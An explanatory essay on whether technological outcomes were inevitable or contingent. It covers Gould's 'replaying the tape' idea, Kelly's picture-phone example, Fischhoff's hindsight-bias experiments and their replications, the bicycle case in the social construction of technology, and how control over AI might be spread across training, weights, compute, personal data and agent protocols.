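# Why technological outcomes look inevitable in hindsight, and what this means for choosing AI futures

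## What it means to call a technological outcome inevitable

Most people know the World Wide Web as a few free services, such as search engines, video sites and social networks, which companies run and fund with advertising. This arrangement is so familiar that it is hard to imagine another, although people did so well before the web existed. Nautilus' *The Future of the Web Is 100 Years Old* recounts how, in the first half of the twentieth century, H. G. Wells imagined a world encyclopedia run by a central agency, whose staff would sort humanity's knowledge and distribute it worldwide. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald planned a universal store of knowledge called the Bridge.

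Internet engineers still disagree about how differently the web could have developed. In a mailing-list discussion of why the web became so centralised, Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, pointed to economies of scale and tipping points (Cerf, 2025, in *The web as wind and whirlwind*). Those forces would have operated under many different policies. In the same discussion, Carpenter (2025) asked what would have happened if the Clinton administration had never set out to commercialise the internet. In *The web was always about redistribution of power*, the technologist Ben Werdmuller denies that the web had to become a tool of the powerful and blames specific choices of business model and design.

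A technological outcome is inevitable if it would have come about under nearly all realistic changes to earlier events and choices, and contingent if such changes would have altered it.

### How much of the past has to change

We can use the definition as a test by choosing a date before the outcome, considering how later events could realistically have gone differently, and asking how many of those alternatives lead to a different outcome. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, pictures the possible histories as lines on a chart, on which an outcome is inevitable if lines that start apart converge, and contingent if lines that start close together spread out.

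Bouterse counts an alternative as realistic, or historically possible, when nothing known about the time and place rules it out. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could have survived the attempt on his life in 1914, since many people survive assassination attempts. Caesar could not have worn a watch in 49 BC, because everything known about ancient Rome rules it out, even though no law of physics does. By the same standard, a different American policy on commercial use of the internet in the early 1990s is a realistic alternative, but a smartphone in every pocket in 1993 is not.

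Allowing too few changes can also rig the test. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees* (Martin, 2013) reviews a discussion in which the philosopher Ian Hacking raised this difficulty about science. Suppose someone holds that any successful physics would have reached the same results as ours, but counts a physics as successful only if it asks the same questions with the same instruments and assumptions. Their claim is then only that identical investigations give identical results. Calling the commercial web inevitable is similarly uninformative if we take as given the browsers, laws, investors and advertisers of 1998.

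The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed, in *Historical contingency* (1997), that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. By this measure, an outcome that depended on who attended a particular meeting is far more contingent than one that only a world war could have prevented. Hacking had invited readers to rate their own view of science from one (inevitable) to five (contingent). Martin objects to using a scale, because two people who both answer "three" may agree on nothing. One may think that scientists could have asked different questions, the other that they could have settled on different particles. Martin would rather ask what is contingent, and on what. Ben-Menahem's scale is reasonably compatible with Martin's question if one applies the scale to a single, well-specified outcome and does not try to give a whole technology a single score.

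An outcome can be contingent when viewed from an early date and close to inevitable when viewed from a later one. Bouterse notes that, if the history of science is contingent, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because the paths not taken during that century were no longer open. Two historians who seem to disagree about whether an outcome was inevitable may therefore only be judging it from different dates.

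### Determinism, prediction and fate

Inevitability in this sense is easy to confuse with determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, it applies equally to events that a small nudge would have prevented and events that nothing could have stopped, so it can't help us tell them apart. For example, two marbles can obey the same laws but differ in how much their starting points matter. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, while one that drops off a sharp ridge may end up in the opposite valley if its starting point shifts slightly.

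Whether an outcome can be predicted is also a separate question from whether it is settled in advance. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of moving fluid that *Causation Beyond Manipulation* describes as three linked differential equations. The equations involve no chance, but two runs that start almost alike soon become very different. Better measurements extend the forecast only a little, because errors in such a system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, making the starting measurements four times as accurate adds only four days of useful forecast. Conversely, if physicists are right that radioactive decay is a matter of chance, nothing settles in advance when a given atom will decay, but they can still predict how much of a large sample will be left after a year.

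Failure to foresee a technological outcome is poor evidence that it was contingent, since perhaps nobody had the information needed to predict it. A successful forecast is not much better as evidence that an outcome was inevitable, because the forecaster may have guessed right about something that could easily have gone differently.

An inevitable technology comes about through what people do. It is inevitable because so many people with different plans would have ended up doing much the same thing. Calling it inevitable therefore need not imply fatalism, the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does.

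Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, state this view in an unusually pure form. *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people now choose. Despite the name "determinism", this is a claim that different histories would converge on similar technologies, not a claim about the laws of physics. *Human agency at stake* reports a point from one of the company's critics, that one can believe every event has a sufficient cause and still think the claim false. The claim is easier to defend for whole economies over centuries than for one product over ten years.

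### Replaying the tape

The best-known way to think about such questions comes from biology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life's history to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result, very probably without human beings.

The philosopher John Beatty points out in *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould described the experiment in two ways. In some passages the tape restarts from exactly the same state, and in others from a slightly altered one. A restart from the same state can diverge only if chance plays a real part in the process. An altered restart tests how sensitive the outcome is to small changes, and it can diverge even in a fully deterministic world. The altered restart is usually the useful one for the history of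 technology, since historians want to know how events would have changed if someone had made a different decision or missed a meeting.

Nobody can rerun the Cambrian period, but Richard Lenski's laboratory has done something similar with bacteria. It started twelve populations of *E. coli* from identical clones and kept them in identical conditions, in a medium containing citrate, which *E. coli* could not ordinarily feed on. After 30,000 generations none of the populations could use the citrate, but by 31,500 generations one could. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and let them evolve again. When they did, the ability evolved repeatedly. Citrate use was therefore contingent at the outset, but it had become likely in the twelfth population after a certain run of mutations. Other evidence from biology supports Gould less.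 Separate lineages quite often arrive at the same solution, and *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* collects cases from plant chemistry.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable*, the economist Matt Clancy applies Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of history to technology. He asks whether people would still have the wheel, steam engines, computers and social media if history had taken another path soon after *Homo sapiens* evolved. Clancy thinks path dependence, in which the order of early events affects where a process ends, is probably strong but has limits. Different choices could greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms would tend to appear eventually in one way or another. Clancy came to the question through policy, because there would be little point in trying to steer research if every path led to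 the same technologies.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr expects more divergence, largely because he imagines history restarting from an earlier point, with more taken away. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) asks whether other cultures would eventually have made a light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and thinks they would not. The more common question is whether the world would have had the light bulb without Edison. Mokyr separates three points at which history could have branched: whether people come to understand some regularity in nature, whether they then turn that understanding into a technique, and whether a society then adopts the technique. Even if he is right about all this, the light bulb could still have been close to inevitable in 1879, when people already knew about electricity.

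None of these replays amounts to proof. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is more inclined than Mokyr to believe in inevitability, but he concedes in The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history more than once.

### An invention that exists and an invention that prevails

Kelly also noticed that people call inventions "inevitable" in two senses. In the weak sense, which he sets out in The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an invention only has to exist once. Somebody will eventually build almost anything that people can build, if only as a prototype. In the strong sense, the invention has to come into common use and dominate its field, with a momentum that social whims cannot divert.

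Kelly's example is the picture phone. As a boy he saw a working one at AT&T's pavilion at the 1964 New York World's Fair, and everyone expected to have one at home any day. AT&T put the service into New York phone booths and cancelled it ten years later. At its peak it had about 500 paying subscribers. When Kelly wrote about it, 45 years after the fair, he was making free video calls to his daughter in Shanghai, but he still thought video calling was uncommon and was unsure whether it would ever become common. Video calls have since become a routine part of office and family life.

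So was the picture phone inevitable? The question bundles together at least five others, and they have different answers.

1. Does anyone invent it? An artist sketched a picture phone in 1878, two years after the patent on the telephone, and the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938. With so many people arriving at the idea, its existence looks close to inevitable.
2. When does it arrive? AT&T tried to sell it decades before cheap computers and fast connections were available. The timing of those could have been different.
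3. What form does it take? AT&T offered a special telephone. The version that spread is software on general-purpose computers and mobile phones.
4. How widely do people use it? For most of a century hardly anyone did, although nearly everyone had heard of it.
5. Who controls it? Kelly made his calls through Skype, and AT&T had no say in the matter.

Kelly sums up his view by saying that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. He says much the same of the internet and electricity. He thinks some form of electrification was bound to come, but that alternating current favoured central control and direct current favoured local control, so the choice between them affected who would run the system. Clancy draws a similar distinction. He is fairly confident about the first question, at the level of broad paradigms, but thinks the second and third are wide open, and neither his answer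 nor Kelly's settles the fifth.

People often have good evidence that somebody would have invented a technology, and wrongly conclude that its present owner, price and design were inevitable too. The five questions help prevent this mistake. A speaker can also make almost any outcome sound inevitable by describing it vaguely enough. Skype was not inevitable, for example, but "some way to see a distant person while talking" nearly was. Kelly's own test is open to this criticism. He proposes recognising inevitable technologies by their fit with a dozen long-term trends, including complexity, diversity, efficiency and beauty, but it is hard to think of a successful technology that fits none of them.

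### Why an alternative is missing

People often believe an outcome was inevitable because they see no alternative. They may see none for three quite different reasons.

Sometimes an alternative is absent because nobody thought of it. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has written about "unconceived alternatives" to accepted theories, and technologies must have them too. The absence of such an alternative is no evidence about how well it would have worked.

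Sometimes people thought of an alternative and dismissed it. H. G. Wells published a plan for a world encyclopedia, for example, but no government built one. Such a dismissal shows what people at the time judged practical or worth paying for, and they may have judged well or badly.

Sometimes people tried the alternative and it lost. Usenet, a system of discussion groups that thousands of separately run computers copied to one another, carried much of the internet's public conversation before the web. Cerf remembers it as far more distributed than the web and doubts that it could have grown as large. Such a defeat is evidence about the alternative's merits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a good design can fail through bad timing. AT&T's picture phone failed completely, for example, but video calling succeeded a few decades later.

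### The layers of distributed AI

All of these distinctions apply to the unsettled question of whether a few companies or many parties will control artificial intelligence. In distributed AI, control over models, computing, personal data and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is spread among many parties. Control can be concentrated in one of its five layers and spread out in another.

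| Layer | What it consists of | One party has control when | Many parties have control when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The computation that turns data into a model | Only one developer can afford to train capable models | Many companies, universities or public bodies train their own |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model | The developer keeps them and sells access | Anyone can download and run them, as with an open-weight model |
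| Computers that run models | Chips in data centres or in users' own machines | Everyone has to rent from the same owner | Users run models themselves or choose among many hosts |
| Personal context | The memories, files and preferences that an assistant holds about its user | The assistant's maker stores them and the user cannot take them elsewhere | The user keeps them and can give them to any assistant |
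| Rules between agents | The conventions by which agents identify one another, exchange data and pay | One platform sets the rules and can shut others out | Agents follow an open protocol, a public set of rules that anyone's software can use |

The layers interact. In *Into the mist*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts what will happen once open-weight models can support agents like those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He says the ability to control such agents through company platforms will drop to zero, and the agents will spread as far as the available computing allows. But if computing sets the limit, whoever owns the computers still has a good deal of control, and open weights have moved control from one layer to another.

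The internet is a precedent for a system that is open in one layer and closed in others. Its basic protocols are public, but Carpenter counts near-monopolies both in what he calls the plumbing, such as cloud hosting and the main carriers, and in the services on top, such as search and social media. For AI agents, much of the plumbing may not exist yet, including the rules for how agents interact. Battelle Media's *Is OpenAI Today's Netscape Or Is It AOL* (2025) argues that the present internet cannot support a world of AI agents without a redesign as radical as the invention of the web, and that today's consumer AI may resemble the closed online services that came before the web more than the early web itself.

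## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of what was likely

People tend to judge an outcome as more likely, or easier to foresee, once they have learned that it happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It makes a fair answer difficult when someone asks whether the web could have turned out differently, because they already know how it did. Most experiments on the bias concern wars, elections, medical diagnoses and general-knowledge questions, but a few concern inventions.

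### An experiment with an obscure war

The research grew out of Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Fischhoff wanted an event that students could reason about without knowing how it ended. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he had them read a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The passage said that the Gurkas had only some 12,000 men but were brave, and that the country suited their raids. It also said that the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, the troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers became cautious only after several defeats. Fischhoff gave the students four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one.

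In one run of the experiment, Fischhoff randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of twenty. The "Before" group read only the passage. Each of the four "After" groups also read a sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. The British did win the war, so three of the After groups read something false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage, with the four probabilities adding up to 100%. They also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the result.

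The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that each group assigned to each outcome.

| What the group read had happened | British victory | Gurka victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate, settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Before group) | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurka victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
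| Stalemate, settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Every After group gave the outcome it had read about a higher probability than the Before group did. These increases are easier to compare using odds, which are the probability that an outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not. The Before group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, or odds of about 0.51 (33.8/66.2). Students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%, or odds of about 1.34 (57.2/42.8), so reading about the victory multiplied the odds by about 2.6. The probability of a stalemate with a settlement rose by fewer percentage points, from 12.3% to 27.0%, but its odds also grew by a factor of about 2.6.

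Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons between a Before group and an After group, the After group gave the reported outcome a higher probability. The After group's odds were between 1.2 and 3.5 times the Before group's, with a mean of 1.96. The British victory showed the largest rise in probability, 23.4 percentage points, compared with a mean of 10.8.

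The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. In a Hebrew-language version, the Before group rated the relevance of the officers' late lesson in caution at an average of 4.28 out of 7. Students who read about a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who read about a Gurka victory rated it 4.11. The lesson helps explain how the British could have won after a bad start, but does little to explain a defeat.

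Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism" to distinguish it from the philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen. Only 2.1% of the students in the After groups went as far as that belief and gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%. A student who gives a British victory a probability of 57% still thinks the war could easily have ended differently.

### How far an outcome should change an estimate

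The After groups may have been right to raise their estimates, since an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff made this point himself. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), a paper on remembered predictions, he and Ruth Beyth illustrated it with an urn containing an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The best estimate for blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise, reaching 57% if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

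We can do the same calculation for a war. Suppose a historian thinks the British army was equally likely to have been strong or weak. A strong army would have had a 90% chance of winning, and a weak one 30%. Before learning the result, the historian should put the chance of a British victory at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is 60%.

Then the historian learns that the British won. A strong army wins three times as often as a weak one, so the probability that the army was strong rises from 50% to 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%. If the same two armies fought the war again from the same starting point, the estimated chance of a British victory would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 75%. The historian should therefore raise the estimate from 60% to 75%, but not to certainty, because even a strong army would have lost one time in ten.

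A rise from 60% to 75% doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3. This is almost exactly the average change that Fischhoff measured, so his first experiment does not show by itself that the students made a mistake. Most of them were learning from false reports, but they could not have known that. The four After groups' estimates for their own outcomes add up to 171%, but this does not show a mistake either, because each group had different evidence. Fischhoff conceded that nobody can say what the correct probability is for a unique event like this war.

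How much we should learn from an outcome depends on how unsure we were about its causes. If both hypotheses had given the British a 60% chance, their victory would have left the estimate at 60%, just as a single heads gives no reason to doubt a coin known to be fair.

The calculation also separates two questions that people easily confuse: how likely the outcome was, given everything we know now, and how likely it should have seemed at the time. In the example the answers are 75% and 60%, and a person who answers 75% to both is showing hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, makes the same distinction with a medical case. A doctor deciding on treatment should use a new X-ray that clearly shows a tumour, but it is unfair to use that X-ray to argue that an earlier doctor should have seen the tumour in an older, unclear one.

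The success of video calling is good evidence that people wanted it more than the picture phone's failure suggested, but it hardly shows that Kevin Kelly was foolish to doubt the technology.

### Recovering an earlier point of view

Fischhoff's next experiment tested whether people can keep these questions separate. He gave 80 students the same kinds of passage, each with an outcome, and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they could do this, their answers would have matched those of the Before groups, but in 13 of 16 comparisons they gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the Before groups had. The average difference was 9.2 percentage points, not much less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, in which nobody had asked the students to ignore the outcome.

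This is better evidence of a mistake, but it is not overwhelming. The effect almost disappeared for the British victory, which students trying to ignore the outcome gave 29.8% and the Before group gave 29.4%. Fischhoff attributed the weak results for this war to sampling error. The Before groups were reused from his first experiment and included some students from a different university, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

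In a third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. In 14 of 16 cases, those who knew an outcome guessed a higher probability for it than a comparison group did, by an average of 8.7 points. Anyone who wonders why engineers in the early 1990s did not foresee that a few companies would dominate the web has a similar task, and may assume the engineers knew things that nobody yet knew.

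People can make this mistake about their own opinions too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they unexpectedly asked the same students to remember or reconstruct their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% tended to recall lower probabilities.

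Some psychologists regard these errors as a by-product of useful learning. In a 2023 experiment described in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur had people estimate values for some objects and then learn the true values of other objects in the same domain. Afterward, people remembered their first estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and they estimated the values of new objects more accurately. They had learned about the whole domain and could not fully set that knowledge aside when recalling their first estimates.

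### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Two teams recently repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome, and got very different results. Both measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a clear effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives an average *d* of 0.60 from 890 participants. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who do not.

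Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) ran the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When they pooled all their comparisons in *Hindsight Bias*, they got a *d* of 0.12, which would put the typical informed person above only about 55% of uninformed people. Their confidence interval, from 0.07 to 0.37, is centered on 0.22, so one of the figures may be a misprint, but the effect would be small either way.

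The atlas lists a 2024 study by Pinto as another failed replication. Pinto, like Seda and colleagues, combined Fischhoff's experiment with a study of depressive symptoms, and used almost the same words to report finding no difference. The two entries probably describe the same participants at different stages of one project, although neither confirms this. Counting them as two independent failures would be a mistake.

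Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how knowing the result of a scientific study affects expectations about future ones. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records an average *d* of 0.40 from 608 participants. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly papers on hindsight bias, so the evidence for it does not depend on these few experiments. The Brazilian result is still a good reason not to expect the same effect size everywhere, especially when people read about unfamiliar events they have no stake in.

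### Remembering, foreseeing and feeling that it had to happen

One reason for the uneven results may be that psychologists have used a single name for several effects. Roese and Vohs distinguish three of them:

- **Memory distortion:** people misremember their own predictions ("I said it would happen").
- **Inevitability:** people think that the world had to turn out as it did ("it had to happen").
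- **Foreseeability:** people think that they could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen").

The Nixon study measured memory distortion. Fischhoff's first experiment came closest to measuring felt inevitability, which matters most for the history of technology.

These effects often don't vary together. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, studied them mainly in political elections and found that memory distortion and the impression of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. In another study, they found that memory distortion and the impression of necessity also varied separately. Roese and Vohs propose a looser connection, in which someone who believes "I knew it would happen" will usually also believe that it had to happen, but not the other way round. They acknowledge that there is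 little evidence for this so far.

Self-interest may explain part of the difference. People who had some control over a failure often say that nobody could have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders have no blame to avoid, and can flatter themselves that they knew. For example, supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after he lost Israel's 1999 election than his opponents did. By the same reasoning, the founder of a failed internet company might insist that the failure was both inevitable and impossible to foresee. Someone who admits that nobody predicted an outcome may therefore still believe it was inevitable.

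The feeling of inevitability seems to come mainly from explanation. According to Roese and Vohs, people show more hindsight bias when they can find a simple cause for what happened or tell a good story about it. Even a surprising outcome can seem inevitable once people have found a satisfying explanation for it. Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people understand the future better than the past in one respect. People looking ahead can see that many causes may combine to produce many different results, but people looking back start from the one result that occurred and search for what led to it, so they neglect chance and the other results the same causes could have produced.

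Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards. Someone who traces the path from the exit to the entrance may never notice the turnings where a person coming the other way could have got lost. Similarly, a history of the web that works back from today's largest companies to their founders may miss the points where events could have gone differently, regardless of which records historians choose to use.

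### Inventions that seem obvious

Patent law regularly requires people to ignore what they know about a technology. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, explains that this judgment must rest on the state of the field at a particular date, which under current American law is the application's effective filing date. Judges and jurors may not consider the question until years later, when the invention has become familiar.

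*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports the first experiment on hindsight bias in patent law. Some mock jurors knew only the problem an inventor had faced, while others also knew the solution. Those who knew the solution were much more likely to think it would have been obvious, according to a law teacher's summary on the blog Patently-O (2006). Mandel concluded that hindsight bias distorts patent decisions more than other legal judgments. Jurors who discussed the question and gave a collective answer were just as susceptible as those who answered alone, according to a summary on the 271 Patent Blog (2006).

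The effect may be so large partly because the legal question is vague. In *The Non-Obvious Problem*, Mandel complains that the law does not specify how much innovation a patent requires, or how to establish the ordinary level of skill in a field. Without a fixed standard, a person can easily assume that an idea was easy to find because it looks simple once finished.

Mandel's results are the best experimental evidence that hindsight bias affects beliefs about technology in particular. They concern whether someone would have come up with an invention, which is the first of the five questions about the picture phone. Mandel did not test whether people make equally large mistakes about when an invention would have spread or who would have ended up controlling it.

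### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even though participants knew about it and had been told to avoid it. Mandel likewise found that jury instructions with an explicit warning did not reduce the effect. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that reconstructing how things looked at the time might help. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), however, credit warnings with limited success in *Hindsight Bias*, mostly with trivia questions.

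Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. An early meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, found less of it among experts. Roese and Vohs point out that a later one, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no connection between expertise and the bias.

The most consistently successful remedy is to explain how something else could have happened. In one study, physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several possible diagnoses, including alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though it did not disappear. The exercise counters the habit of stopping at the first explanation that comes to mind.

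Thinking of alternative outcomes can reduce hindsight bias, but it can backfire if people have to think of too many. In several studies, participants who explained two alternatives showed less hindsight bias than those who had to find ten. Most people find it hard to think of ten, and they seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. When experimenters led participants to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives.

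The kind of alternative people imagine also matters. A person who thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won the match" imagines a different result but also neatly explains the real one. Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts can increase hindsight bias. Someone who says that Usenet would have survived if it had been easier to use may likewise become more convinced that it was bound to lose.

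In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001, online 2017) studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways history could have gone differently. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory, and who preferred settled explanations, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course. Tetlock and Lebow then tested the effect of "unpacking", which means dividing a broad possibility into more specific ones. They asked experts how likely peaceful and more violent ends to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been at different points. When the experts considered particular kinds of violence separately, such as a conventional war confined to the Caribbean or the use of nuclear weapons, their estimates added up to much more than their estimate for violence in general.

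Unpacking the violent outcomes into specific kinds made the peaceful ending seem less inevitable to experts, but their estimates for peace and all the kinds of violence then added up to well over 100%, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude one another. Anyone who imagines many other ways the web could have developed can make the same mistake, because small probabilities for each can add up to too much. A simple check is to make the estimates for all the alternatives, including what really happened, add up to 100%.

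A written prediction can correct a false memory of what one used to think, as it did in the Nixon study, but it may not prevent the result from seeming obvious afterwards. Many scientists now preregister their studies by publicly recording their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, and some had expected this to protect them from hindsight bias. Rubin, who writes about scientific methods, quotes the conclusions of Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), who first tested this idea. They were surprised to find no support for it, and now suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

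## How histories of technology lose the alternatives

Hindsight bias would distort our picture of past technologies even if we had complete records of them, and the records we do have cover successful designs better than failed ones. Users write about a successful design and companies keep its drawings, whereas a design that fails early has few users, its manufacturer may go bankrupt, and the people who believed in it usually move on to other work.

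While writing *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran struggled to find out what Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, had done in his last years. Rosenblatt was a pioneer of neural networks, which consist of simple linked units and learn by adjusting the strength of the links. In the late 1960s he was working on Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971. Olazaran found information about his later projects "deeply buried" and had to rely on what former colleagues remembered. Historians would probably know much more about Tobermory if neural networks had been the leading approach to AI at the time.

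Writers then choose from what remains. The economic historian R. H. Tawney complained in 1912 that historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down the ones they swallowed up. Thomas Kuhn, whom Olazaran quotes, saw the same habit in science textbooks. After each revolution in a science, authors rewrite the textbooks so that earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's problems. Textbook writers can do this honestly, since engineering students mostly need to learn about designs that work.

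The historian Thomas Misa argued in 1988 that people who write about whole economies over long periods tend to present machines as driving events, while those who study particular firms and workshops find disputes and choices. But the close-up view can also mislead, because a choice that looked open inside one workshop may have made no difference if competitors would soon have forced everyone to adopt the same machine.

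### The bicycle

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed a way of writing the history of technology that includes the designs that lost out. They called it the social construction of technology, and their main example was the bicycle.

In the 1870s the leading bicycle was the high-wheeler, or Ordinary. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so makers built that wheel very large to carry the rider further with each turn of the pedals. The rider sat almost above the axle, and a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars.

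In this method, the historian first identifies the relevant social groups, meaning groups whose members share an understanding of what the object is, whether or not they use it. For the high-wheeler, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists", and other accounts add older men. The historian then asks what problem each group saw.

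| Group | What the high-wheeler was to them | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Young athletic men | A fast machine for sport and showing off | More speed |
| Women | A dangerous machine, very hard to ride in a long skirt | A lower seat and room for the skirt |
| Older men | A dangerous machine | Less risk of a fall |
| Anti-cyclists | A nuisance on the road | Fewer bicycles |

Different groups can understand the same object differently and so disagree about whether it works, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. For example, the height of the high-wheeled bicycle made it exciting to young men but useless to older men.

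Makers responded with many designs, some of which moved the saddle back or shrank the front wheel. In 1879 Harry Lawson patented a bicycle with a chain driving the rear wheel, so a small wheel could travel as far per turn of the pedals as a large one. John Kemp Starley's Rover, a chain-driven "safety bicycle", followed in 1885. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* stresses that all these machines had an equal claim to be called bicycles at the time, and that historians have to explain how one of them became the standard design.

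A dispute reaches closure when the relevant groups come to see the problem as solved. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, describes two ways this can happen. In rhetorical closure, people declare the problem solved, as bicycle makers did when they advertised their machines as safe. The other way is to redefine the problem. The standard example is the air tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop offered in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Many people thought it ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists did not care about vibration, but they changed their minds when it turned out to be faster. By 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame.

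Pinch and Bijker also borrowed a rule from the sociology of science, often called symmetry, that historians should explain true and false beliefs in the same terms. Physicists once believed in both X-rays and N-rays, and only X-rays exist, but a historian should not explain the belief in X-rays by their reality and the belief in N-rays by human error. Similarly, a historian of technology should not say that the safety bicycle succeeded because it worked better and the high-wheeler failed because its riders were foolish. The historian has to ask who wanted each bicycle and what they wanted it for.

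This rule is good for gathering evidence because historians who follow it have to examine the losing side of the argument. But physical performance still explains part of the outcome. The racers' interest in speed was a social fact, but the air tyre won them over because it was faster.

### Who is missing from the bicycle's history

In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1993) objected that the method almost entirely disregards what a technology does to people once it has prevailed. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. Some people have no voice in a design but must live with it, and powerful interests may deliberately exclude others or keep certain options from being discussed. A history of groups negotiating over a design can then make a very unequal contest look like an agreement.

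The air tyre illustrates both complaints. It increased the demand for rubber, and in the 1890s the rulers of the Congo Free State forced people to collect rubber under threat of terrible violence. The bicycle study does not include those people among its groups. Researchers using its method would have trouble finding them, because they identify groups by looking for people who mention the object in similar ways. Groups that left few documents are therefore left out of the history, much as failed designs are.

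One reply is that Pinch and Bijker were asking why a design prevailed, and a historian can answer that without tracing all its effects. This answers the complaint about consequences better than the one about power, because power bears directly on why designs prevail. Other scholars have mostly accepted Winner's point and tried to repair the method. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, adds ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations to explain why some groups have more influence than others. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, combines the study of particular designs with an explicitly political theory of technology.

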